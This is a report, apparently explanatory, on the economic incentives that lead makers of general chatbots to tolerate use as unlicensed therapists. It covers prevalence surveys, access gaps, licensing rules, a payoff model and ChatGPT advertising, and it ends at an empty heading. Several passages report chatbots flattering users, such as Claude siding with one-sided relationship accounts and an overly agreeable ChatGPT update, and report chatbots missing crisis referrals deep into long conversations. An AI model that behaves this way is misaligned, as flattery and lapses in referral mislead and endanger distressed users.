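# Why makers of general chatbots tolerate their use as unlicensed therapists: the economic incentives

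## Why people take mental-health problems to general chatbots

General-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are chatbots that companies sell for almost any task. They use large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible replies to whatever a person types. People use them to draft letters and fix code, but many also tell them about panic attacks, low moods and thoughts of suicide. No state has licensed these products to practise therapy, and no regulator has cleared them as a treatment. The companies know about this use and mostly let it continue. Their gains and risks depend first on how many people use chatbots this way and what help those people would otherwise have.

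Companion chatbots and therapy chatbots serve some of the same needs as general chatbots. A companion chatbot is designed to keep up a personal relationship with the user. On Character.AI, for example, people chat with characters that they or other users have made. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report for two American consumer groups, describes tests of five of the site's most-used "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters, so the boundary between companionship and therapy is already blurred there. A therapy chatbot, such as Wysa, is built and marketed for mental-health support. According to *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of psychiatry and law, mental-health professionals supervise the design of such programs, which often follow a script and are labelled as an addition to a licensed professional's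 care. People can put any of these products to therapeutic use, meaning use to relieve, manage or understand a mental-health problem, whatever the company intended.

In the United States each state licenses its own therapists, and the details vary by state and profession. An applicant ordinarily needs a graduate degree, a long period of practice under the supervision of someone who already holds a licence, and a pass in an examination. After that the therapist answers to a state board, which hears complaints and can suspend or revoke the licence. Confidentiality comes with the job. A therapist must keep what a patient says private, and explains at the outset the circumstances that would force a breach, such as an intention to commit suicide or kill someone. A therapist who breaks confidence without such a reason faces professional and legal consequences, and one who gives harmful advice risks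 a malpractice suit. An assistant has no licence to lose. Nor does the law protect its conversations in the same way, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in July 2025. (Which conversations count as therapy in the first place is something state laws answer differently.)

### How many people do it

*Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) cites a review that found published estimates of such use ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users. A range that wide is nearly useless unless we know what each study counted.

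Relationships and personal reflection, the category closest to therapeutic use, made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper co-written by OpenAI staff. The study applied an automated classifier to a representative sample of conversations and found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing accounted for nearly 80%. The 1.9% probably misses some therapeutic use, since a question about sleeping badly because of anxiety could easily be classified as health and self-care, which the study counts as practical guidance. Even so, it is far below what would be expected from the claim in *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, that therapy and companionship are a primary use. The brief cites a *Harvard Business Review* analysis that drew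 on forums such as Reddit and Quora, where people are more likely to post about a chatbot's help with a personal crisis than about its help with a routine task.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as "affective", a label covering interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a higher figure, roughly 6%, but it counts conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Careers accounted for 26% of those conversations and money for another 11%, so the difference between 2.9% and 6% doesn't show whether therapeutic use grew.

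Estimates of how many chatbot conversations concern mental health can depend heavily on the definition used. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied two definitions to the same public collection of 620,699 ChatGPT conversations, using the same classifier. The strict definition, which required a real, identifiable person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, matched 1,317 conversations (0.21%). The loose one, which required only that mental health come up at least peripherally, matched 30,394 (4.90%), about 23 times as many. Neither number is exact, because human reviewers found that about a third of the conversations the classifier flagged in a validation sample did not concern mental health. People whose chats end up in a public collection may also be more guarded than most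 users.

Counting users gives a larger share than counting messages, for a simple reason. Someone who sends a hundred messages a week, three of them about her depression, adds very little to the message count but is one whole person in the user count. The gap shows up in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published that October:

| Sign that OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
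|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two figures in the suicide row are not quite comparable, because the user figure counts only explicit signs while the message figure includes implicit ones. The categories also overlap, so the rows can't be added together. All of the rows count signs of emergency or dependence, so they leave out people talking through ordinary work stress or depression without suicidal thoughts.

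Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied the 0.15% rate for signs of suicidal planning to the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week and got 1.2 million. The user base has since grown to more than 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and to 1.2 billion that September, according to the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If the old rate still held, the number would now be 1.8 million people a week. This figure is only an illustration, because the rate is a year older than the user count, and both the models and the people using them have changed in between.

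OpenAI itself raises a second reason for caution, which is that detectors for rare events produce many false alarms. If 0.15% of users truly show the signs, and a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand other users, about 40% of its flags will be false. Missed cases, on the other hand, lower the count. A weekly figure also understates how many people are affected over a year, unless the same people are in crisis every week.

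Surveys produce the highest figures because respondents report what they remember doing over a year or a lifetime, so someone who turned to a chatbot on a single bad night counts as a user. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who had used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had. Earlier studies found similar rates. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* collects American samples in which 24%, 35% and 49% of adults had used language models this way, the last from a sample of 499 people with a past or present mental-health condition. It matters whether a percentage is of all adults, AI users or people who are already unwell, but headlines tend to leave this out.

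Two surveys of young people, carried out within months of each other in early 2025, produced very different estimates of how many use AI for help with their mental health. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) found that 13.1% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought such advice, which would be about 5.4 million people. In England, a University of Oxford team surveyed 24,132 students for *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, and only 2.7% reported using AI for this purpose.

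Age explains part of the gap. The American rate was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21, and the paper's weights imply about 8% among those aged 12 to 17, who are closer in age to the English students. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the rest. The Americans reported whether they had *ever* sought "advice or help" from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. The English students had to pick chatbots from a list of sources of *mental health support* they had used in the past year, alongside clinical services. A fifteen-year-old who asked ChatGPT how to stop being angry at a friend could count that as advice without thinking of it as mental health support. The English schools also joined mainly through local authorities, mostly around Oxfordshire and Liverpool, so they are not a random sample of the country.

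The American team repeated its survey in November 2025. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share had risen to 19.2%, or about 8 million people. The new question added "stressed" to the list of feelings and named more products, including Character.AI. These changes may explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it.

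Mental-health conversations make up a small share of a company's chatbot traffic, even though a survey of its customers would find that a large minority have tried using the chatbot this way at least once.

### What they are short of

Professional care is scarce and, in the United States, often expensive. Hengesbach and Winters quote one expert's estimate of 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider. McBain and colleagues cite figures showing that 40% of American adolescents who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental-health care. Even with a public health service, the United Kingdom has about 1.8 million people on waiting lists for mental-health care. People can use a chatbot at any hour, without insurance or a waiting list.

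Few studies have asked people directly why they chose a general-purpose assistant. One that did is *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 393 former users of Ash, Slingshot AI's therapy chatbot, after it left the UK in January 2026. General-purpose AI was the main source of support for 27.1%, a private therapist for 8.1%, and the National Health Service for 4.9%, while 26% had no support at all. The 157 people who used general-purpose AI for support could give several reasons, and 78.3% cited instant access and 73.9% cited cost. Only 18.5% said that it had felt more helpful than the alternatives.

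That last figure is somewhat suspect. All but one of the paper's authors came from Slingshot, which benefits if general-purpose assistants look like a poor substitute, and only 5.3% of the people invited took part. The participants had also already chosen software once. But the ranking of reasons fits other evidence. Anthropic reports in its 2026 study that users told Claude they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional.

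Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, because many of these users already have some care. In the English survey, Dolan reports, 92.1% of the students who used chatbots for support had also had help from somewhere else, and 46.1% had used formal health or social care, but 63.2% wanted more. In the American follow-up, young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot (27.7%, against 19.2% overall). The most likely explanation is that people in greater distress seek help from several sources at once, and that an hour with a clinician every few weeks leaves long gaps between sessions.

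The role of stigma is harder to establish. McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult. The researchers suggest that chatbots let people avoid the stigma of opening up to parents or peers. That seems right for some young people, but their silence is weak evidence of shame, because teenagers do not tell others most of what they type into their phones.

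Fear of being reported may also lead people to chatbots, though the evidence for this is even thinner. A suicidal person has reason to hold back from a therapist, because confidentiality has exceptions and an honest answer might lead to a call to the family or a stay in hospital. Talking to a chatbot appears to carry no such risk. McBain and colleagues did not ask about this fear in any of their surveys, and the Ash questionnaire listed "more private" as a reason without specifying from whom, so the size of the effect is unknown. The sense of safety may also be misplaced. All five characters that Hengesbach and Winters tested said that the conversation was confidential, but Character.AI's terms allow it to share user data with third parties.

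### What users say about the help

Most people who try it say it helped. In the first American survey, 92.7% of those who had sought advice found it somewhat or very helpful, and 65.5% sought it at least monthly. The 92.7% comes from only 112 ratings in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents*: 31 very helpful, 73 somewhat helpful and 8 not helpful. In the follow-up, the combined figure was 91.7%, of which only 25.0% was "very helpful".

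The answer options favour the chatbots. Respondents could choose only very, somewhat or not helpful, so someone who felt indifferent would probably pick "somewhat". The English survey also offered a neutral answer, and only 55.9% called the support helpful, while 12.8% called it unhelpful.

Even a better survey question would not measure clinical benefit. To know whether a treatment works, researchers need to record symptoms before and after it, and compare the change with what happens to similar people who did not get it, because low moods often lift by themselves. The American surveys did neither. They also did not ask about diagnoses, and the follow-up states that it does not assess the quality of the care. Users are not well placed to judge that quality either. Economists call a service a credence good when buyers cannot judge its quality well even after using it. Therapy is a fair example,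 because a session that leaves someone feeling worse may have done more good than a pleasant one.

Users' ratings are a less reliable guide to whether a chatbot helped them because language models tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. McBain and colleagues suggest that their respondents may have been rating this sycophancy. Anthropic's classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of Claude's guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships, where Claude typically heard one side and agreed that the other person was in the wrong. The user in such a conversation would very likely call it helpful. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that people's language became slightly more positive during supportive conversations, but noted that this does not show any lasting emotional benefit.

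The wider public is less positive. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, a Pew Research Center analysis, found that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental-health support than think they help. This is also opinion, and many respondents have probably never used chatbots this way.

Better evidence exists for a program called Therabot. In a randomised trial that Dartmouth researchers published in 2025, its users' depressive symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. But Therabot's makers built it for therapy and trained it on material from clinical practice, so the result does not carry over to ChatGPT.

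## What it means for a company to tolerate a use

Unlike Therabot's makers, OpenAI did not build its chatbot for therapy, but it knows that people use it that way and lets them. In this report, a company tolerates a use if it knows about the use and could restrict it, but neither sells the product for that purpose nor stops people from using it that way. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "tolerate", which can cover anything from ignorance to quiet encouragement.

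Suppose a café owner sees students working at her tables all afternoon. She is tolerating this use if she leaves the wifi on but doesn't advertise the café as an office. She would be promoting it if she rented out desks by the hour, and prohibiting it if she asked the students to leave. A "no laptops" sign that she never enforces is closer to tolerance than to prohibition.

Tolerance also differs from negligence, which in law means harming someone by failing to take the care one owes them. A company can let people talk to its chatbot about depression and take great care over the replies, or very little. It can also be negligent about a use it never noticed but should have.

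A company tolerates a use only if it can detect it, because otherwise it could restrict the use only by withdrawing the product. Detection can be partial. OpenAI can estimate what share of its users show signs of suicidal planning and still be unsure whether a particular user is one of them. A novelist writing a depressed character, a nursing student revising for an exam and a man too depressed to get out of bed may all type similar words.

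### What the companies know and control

OpenAI has publicly acknowledged this use. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), the company wrote that people were turning to ChatGPT for life advice, coaching and support, and that it sometimes encountered users in serious distress. A month earlier, Altman made his remark about confidentiality while describing young people who use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach.

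Anthropic has counted these conversations itself. Both companies also gave Transluce, a non-profit lab that tests AI systems, anonymised information about how real users seek mental-health support, which Transluce used to make its 2026 evaluation more realistic. The evidence that Google and Meta know about this use is less direct. Transluce tested their models on simulated users in crisis, and Google DeepMind gave it special access for the work, so Google at least knows that outsiders consider the use common enough to study.

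There is good evidence that OpenAI can treat these conversations differently from others. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem at more length before replying. Its classifiers already blocked some replies that went against the model's safety training. Since May 2026, adults have been able to nominate a friend or relative whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and human reviewers detect a risk of self-harm (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

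OpenAI has also changed the replies themselves. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, OpenAI scored its October 2025 version of GPT-5 at 92% compliance with the behaviour it wanted, against 27% for the version from that August. The company wrote the test, defined good behaviour and deliberately chose hard cases, so neither number describes ordinary conversations. But a change that large in about two months strongly suggests that the company has some control over the replies.

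Most of this evidence concerns crises. Ordinary unhappiness is harder to detect, and a filter that caught all of it would also catch many other conversations. Still, a company doesn't need a perfect filter to restrict a use. It could train the model to answer any request for emotional support with two sentences and a referral, and accept that the novelist would sometimes get the same reply.

### Crisis referrals and break reminders

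OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. This restricts one part of therapeutic use, but it does not affect the much larger number of people who talk to ChatGPT about anxiety or a bad marriage.

Break reminders restrict use even less. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up that appears in a long session and asks whether this is a good time for a break. Its two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Someone who has spent three hours describing her divorce can dismiss it with one click and carry on.

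A company's announcement that its chatbot refers people to help is also weak evidence that the chatbot does so. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide but, after many more messages, give an answer that went against its safeguards. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes handle roleplay and creative writing about suicide poorly. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 2026) reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. If a chatbot detects distress and continues the conversation without referring the user, the company is in practice tolerating the use, even if its stated policy is to redirect.

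### Rules about licensed advice

For a while, OpenAI's written rules appeared to prohibit using its chatbot as an unlicensed therapist. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in the version effective 29 October 2025, barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a suitably licensed person took part, and gave law and medicine as examples. The clause was already public by 3 October, when a copy of the policies containing it was printed.

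It was never clear how the clause applied to someone using ChatGPT alone. OpenAI addressed the policy to its users, but a woman who asks how to stop her panic attacks is not providing advice. If anyone is, it is OpenAI. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, told organisations that people could still ask the model for medical or legal advice, and that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit liability for the answers. FindLaw, a legal information site, compared the arrangement to a nudge and a wink. On that reading, the clause was a rule that OpenAI stated but did not enforce.

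OpenAI has since rewritten the ban. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of the kind that requires a licence, again unless a professional is involved. Users also may not state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials, which is a rule against holding out. A start-up that builds a therapy app on OpenAI's models therefore needs a licensed professional before the app can offer tailored treatment advice. A person who asks ChatGPT about her own depression now seems to fall outside the ban, and nothing in the policy requires her to involve a professional.

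OpenAI's changelog for the revision lists model training, children, high-stakes uses and national security, but not the licence clause, so the company's reason for changing the clause is unknown. There is no evidence connecting the change to a lawsuit that CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reported on 16 October 2026, five days before OpenAI announced the new policy, and a revision covering so many subjects probably took longer than that to draft. The lawsuit was over advice that ChatGPT had allegedly given a man about his medication before he was hospitalised.

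Google and Anthropic also use disclaimers about legal advice to shift responsibility to users, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. A company that issues such a disclaimer can still be tolerating the use, because it is trying to change who bears the risk while the use continues.

### ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI began to promote a related use of ChatGPT, answering questions about health. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a separate space within ChatGPT where people could connect medical records and wellness apps, then ask about test results, diets or insurance. OpenAI reported that more than 230 million people a week were already asking health and wellness questions, and said ChatGPT would suggest moving into Health when someone began such a conversation elsewhere. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications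 business, presented the product as a response to problems with access to health care, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions*.

OpenAI added that Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". This caveat has a legal purpose, because a product's intended use largely decides whether US law treats it as a medical device. Futurism, a technology news site, called the caveat self-defeating, which is understandable because people who upload their blood tests generally want a diagnosis.

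The launch announcement covers cholesterol, sleep patterns and weight-loss drugs, but never mentions anxiety, depression or therapy. So OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as a source of health information but only tolerated its use as a therapist.

Some of OpenAI's other statements come closer to promotion. In August 2025, its examples of helpful ChatGPT use included acting as a "sounding board" for a user who feels stuck and wants help untangling their thoughts. Two months later, the company said ChatGPT could be "a supportive space for people to process what they’re feeling". OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a public test for chatbots that the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts and released in September 2026. Earlier tests had mostly covered emergencies, but this one also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships.

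A company that pays experts to measure how well its product supports stressed people does more than tolerate that use. But emotional support is not treatment, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT as a therapist in any of these statements. It is probably fairest to say that OpenAI openly encourages people to talk through their feelings with ChatGPT and tolerates that many of them then use it as therapy.

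### Whether companies choose the use at all

A defender of the companies could object that "tolerate" assumes too much, because users decide what to do with a general-purpose product. A firm that sells notebooks doesn't choose whether its customers write about their depression in them, and it would be odd to say that the firm tolerates this. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, makes the related argument that people have some duty to understand that "the machine is not your mother, your mechanic", much less their doctor.

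Unlike a notebook, a chatbot replies to the user, and its replies come from a model that the company trained and can retrain. The company therefore affects the conversation even if it never chose the subject. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, and then withdrew it. A user who brought the same problem to ChatGPT before, during and after that update could have had three quite different conversations because of OpenAI's changes.

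Companies also influence whether people bring such problems to chatbots at all. Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, argue that simulated empathy and constant availability are design choices that encourage people to confide. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* contrasts the October 2025 safeguards with OpenAI's earlier push to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like. Dignum and colleagues also cite Altman's claim that ChatGPT is like having "a team of PhD level experts in your pocket", which they think extends to therapy at least implicitly. That reading seems a stretch, because the claim is a boast about general expertise, and the former Ash users who turned to general-purpose AI mostly said they did so because it was instant and cheap.

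The objection is partly right. The companies did not create the shortage of therapists, and they can't stop a determined user. Dignum and colleagues concede that people may find workarounds or move to providers with no safeguards.

Saying that a company tolerates a use is also not an accusation, because tolerance may be the best choice available. Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo, researchers at the non-profit Data & Society, criticize chatbot companies in Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health*. Yet they acknowledge that for people with limited access to care, a good-enough reply at 2 a.m. may be one of very few options. They want a company's duties to depend on what happens in the conversation, whether or not anybody calls it therapy.

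### The four options

A company that knows people use its chatbot for therapy can refuse that use, redirect them to human help, support them without making a clinical claim, or seek clearance to treat them.

If a company refuses the use, its chatbot declines to discuss the user's mental health, except perhaps to give a crisis number. A company can also refuse in part. Dignum and colleagues propose blocking or redirecting risky topics, capping daily interactions, and erasing past chats so that users don't form a continuing attachment.

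If a company redirects the use, its chatbot talks to users mainly to get them to a person. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT before an acute crisis. Trusted Contact is a smaller step in the same direction. Singh and Garofalo would go further and require live routing to local crisis lines, connections to community clinics and records that independent reviewers could check.

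OpenAI's current approach is closest to support without a clinical claim. The chatbot responds to what users tell it with questions and suggestions for coping, while the company avoids saying that the chatbot diagnoses or treats anyone.

Clearance would mean collecting clinical evidence, submitting it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and then selling the product as a treatment. Woebot, one of the first companies to make a therapy chatbot, shut down partly because meeting the FDA's standards was expensive and difficult, according to Axios' *Tech firms, states look to rein in AI chatbots' mental health advice*.

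A company can mix these options depending on how severe each case is. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, to redirect people who express suicidal intent, and to support most other users.

### A simple payoff

What the company gains from each option can be written as:

payoff = retained revenue + reputation gain − serving cost − safety cost − expected liability − regulatory cost

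Retained revenue is the money from customers who use the chatbot this way and stay. It can be much larger than what the company earns from the conversations themselves, because someone who feels rebuffed about her panic attacks may cancel a subscription she uses mostly for work. A company therefore has revenue at stake in these conversations even if it keeps advertisements out of them. Serving cost is what the company pays for the computing that produces the replies, and safety cost covers detection, testing and expert advice. Expected liability is the chance of a legal loss multiplied by its size, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $300 million counts as $30 million. Regulatory cost is the cost of complying with whatever rules apply.

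The formula has no term for whether the user gets better. The company gains from helping her only if she keeps paying or speaks well of it, and loses from harming her only if she leaves, somebody sues, the press reports it or a regulator acts. People at the company may well care about her for her own sake, but that is not a financial incentive. Nick Jacobson, a Dartmouth researcher who worked on Therabot, told Axios that the current regulatory scheme does not give the leading chatbot companies an incentive to make their products safe for mental-health use. He may be right about regulation, but the companies face other pressures. When OpenAI explained its safeguards in August 2025, it said it was doing so then because of "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises.

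The figures below are invented. They are in millions of dollars a year and serve only to show how the terms interact.

| Option | Retained revenue | Reputation | Serving | Safety | Expected liability | Regulation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 40 | −5 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 0 | **15** |
| Redirect to human help | 70 | +10 | −10 | −20 | −15 | −2 | **33** |
| Support without a clinical claim | 100 | +10 | −20 | −15 | −30 | −5 | **40** |
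| Seek clearance | 110 | +20 | −20 | −40 | −25 | −60 | **−15** |

Refusal still brings in 40 because some of these customers stay for other reasons. It still has a safety cost because the company must detect the conversations it wants to refuse. Redirection has a higher safety cost than support because somebody has to find and vet the people to whom the chatbot sends users.

With these numbers the company chooses support, but support beats redirection by only 7. Suppose courts become more receptive to claims and expected liability doubles for every option. Support falls to 10 and redirection to 18, so the company redirects. If liability triples instead, redirection falls to 3 and refusal, at 5, becomes the best choice. A lawmaker who wanted companies to connect people with therapists could therefore raise liability too far and end up with chatbots that won't discuss the subject.

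Raising liability never makes clearance the best option in this example, because a company that refuses has less to be sued over than one that offers treatment. At the original liability figures, clearance would be the best option only if its regulatory cost fell from 60 to below 5 or it brought in more than 55 in extra revenue, perhaps from health insurers.

The ranking also depends on how many customers leave when a chatbot sends them elsewhere. If redirection kept 78 of revenue instead of 70, it would narrowly beat support even with no change in the law. A company can measure how many leave by testing both approaches on different groups of users, and OpenAI already tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. It also hopes that people whom ChatGPT helps will "subscribe for the long haul".

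## What emotional conversations are worth in revenue

Retained revenue was the biggest number in the invented example above, and it is the hardest to replace with a real figure. A company earns directly from a conversation about depression if the conversation brings in a payment. It earns indirectly if someone who can talk to the chatbot about her depression keeps using it for other things that bring in money. ChatGPT has very little scope to earn directly from such conversations.

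### Subscriptions

ChatGPT's subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. The cheapest plan, Go, costs $8 a month in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The venture capital firm a16z mentions $20 and $200 a month as prices for more expensive AI subscriptions. A Go subscriber who spends an evening talking about her divorce still pays $8, while OpenAI pays for the computing. In the short run, the ideal subscriber pays every month and rarely uses the service, but in the long run she notices the charge and cancels. A flat fee therefore gives the company a reason to want her to come back regularly, but little reason to want her to talk for three hours instead of ten minutes.

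Long conversations use up a free user's messages. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, free users who have given up some of their daily messages to avoid ads may see a banner when they reach the limit, offering a paid plan or a return to ads. Someone who reaches it during a panic attack at 1 a.m. has a strong reason to pay, and the page mentions no exception for people in distress. This is the clearest way an emotional conversation could bring in money directly, but it matters financially only if many people upgrade at such moments.

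### Advertising and the mental-health rule

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the Free and Go plans. A labelled ad can appear below ChatGPT's reply, and OpenAI chooses it by auction, based partly on how well it fits the conversation. The advertiser version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends that advertisers paying per click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.

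Distress could be worth a lot in such an auction. In *Advertising to the distressed*, Gross and van Kolfschooten imagine someone who tells a chatbot about insomnia or anxiety and later sees ads for sleep supplements or expensive therapy apps. OpenAI's rules are meant to prevent the most direct form of this. The company wrote in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. The next sentence reads, "We’ll expand responsibly as safeguards mature and we learn from this test." OpenAI did not specify what would expand. It could mean countries, advertisers or topics, so the sentence leaves open whether ads will later appear in conversations about depression.

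Critics thought the rule was too vague to rely on. A University of Sydney commentary (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not defined "sensitive" and suggested that someone asking how to wind down after a stressful day might see an ad for alcohol delivery. In *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubted that ChatGPT could identify the sensitive topics among billions of personal questions.

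OpenAI has since answered part of this criticism. The 20 November 2026 version of its *Ad policies* bans alcohol ads altogether, keeps the rule against ads in protected conversations, and describes those conversations in more detail. The rule bars ads where a conversation shows unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, significant mental-health distress in a specific person, or a real person's grief, loneliness or relationship distress.

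In April OpenAI ended its blanket block on ads in conversations involving medical, legal or financial advice, but kept blocking them in sensitive ones. Under the current policy, whether ads can appear depends on the person's situation as well as the topic, and a passing reference to something sensitive does not necessarily keep them out. A student who asks how long antidepressants take to work might now see an ad, but a woman who asks the same question because she can't get out of bed should not. The policy has also become broader in one respect, since the November text covers loneliness and a bad marriage, which are not obviously "mental health" topics.

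How well OpenAI enforces the rule is harder to establish. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that SE Ranking, a company that sells ad tracking, found ads on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts it tried. But SE Ranking tested commercial queries, not people describing their own health, so the figure doesn't show whether the safeguard fails. A better test would count the ads shown to simulated users who describe distress.

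A mental-health conversation might also earn ad money later, in a different chat. If a user has ad personalisation turned on, OpenAI may use "past chats and memory" to choose ads, and its help page does not exclude mental-health conversations. A user could talk about her anxiety on Monday and see no ads, then see one for a spa weekend while planning a trip on Thursday. OpenAI says that advertisers never receive her chats or sensitive information about her, but its ad system could use the anxiety conversation to choose the spa ad without telling the advertiser. There is no evidence that this happens, and users can turn personalisation off.

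### How long the rule might last

CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, notes that OpenAI wrote its advertising principles in the present tense and says, slightly unfairly, that it did not commit itself to keeping them. OpenAI did promise always to offer a way to avoid ads, and it listed independent answers, private conversations and user control, but not the mental-health rule, as things that "will always remain true".

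Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in the *New York Times* that commercial incentives could erode early safeguards, the marketing magazine Communicate reported. OpenAI is under financial pressure, with internal documents projecting a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to the NYU Stern centre. Its ad business had more than 100,000 advertisers by October, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

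But OpenAI would probably gain little by dropping this rule against ads today. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, put the ad business at a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages in the NBER working paper that OpenAI staff co-wrote. If those messages earn nothing now and would earn as much as the others once ads were allowed, OpenAI is giving up about $40 million a year. If they earned five times as much as the others, it would be giving up about $200 million.

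Emotional conversations might well earn less than others, because advertisers pay for people who are about to buy something, and a man describing his father's death usually isn't. Ads are much more common in conversations about shopping. SE Ranking saw an ad on about 26% of commercial prompts. Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an academic audit that used 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations, or about three per hundred.

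OpenAI also limits which health companies can advertise on ChatGPT. It bars ads for health coaching and approves other health advertisers case by case, only in the United States. The eligible categories include hospitals, dental services and consumer medical apps, but not psychotherapy. As a result, the firms with the most obvious interest in reaching depressed users mostly can't advertise there.

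Where the rule works, a free user's conversation about her depression earns OpenAI no ad money, and OpenAI still pays for the computing. Any profit from allowing the conversation has to come from what she does the rest of the time.

### Data and habit

Some of the value of an emotional conversation could come from what the user reveals. A company can use conversations to improve its models if its terms and the user's settings allow it, although training a model on what users approve of can make it more sycophantic. Gross and van Kolfschooten argue that chatbot companies turn distress into a commodity, and they cite an estimate of $74.41 billion for the global market in health data. That figure is a poor guide to what a conversation about anxiety is worth to OpenAI, because it covers far more than chatbots and OpenAI says it never sells user data to advertisers.

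The more plausible value is in personalisation, which makes a chatbot more useful and harder to leave. ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations, so someone who has told it about her divorce, her medication and her difficult sister does not have to explain them again. If she moved to a competitor, she would have to start from the beginning. A human therapist who knows a patient's history has the same advantage over a new one.

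The habit of using one assistant for everything works similarly. OpenAI describes its aim as a "personal super-assistant" that helps people do almost anything. A user who opens ChatGPT at night because she can't sleep is more likely to open it the next morning to plan dinner, and OpenAI can show her an ad for a meal kit in that conversation. Memory and habit don't bring in payments by themselves, but each makes it more likely that she will still be using ChatGPT when something else does.

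### What an average user brings in

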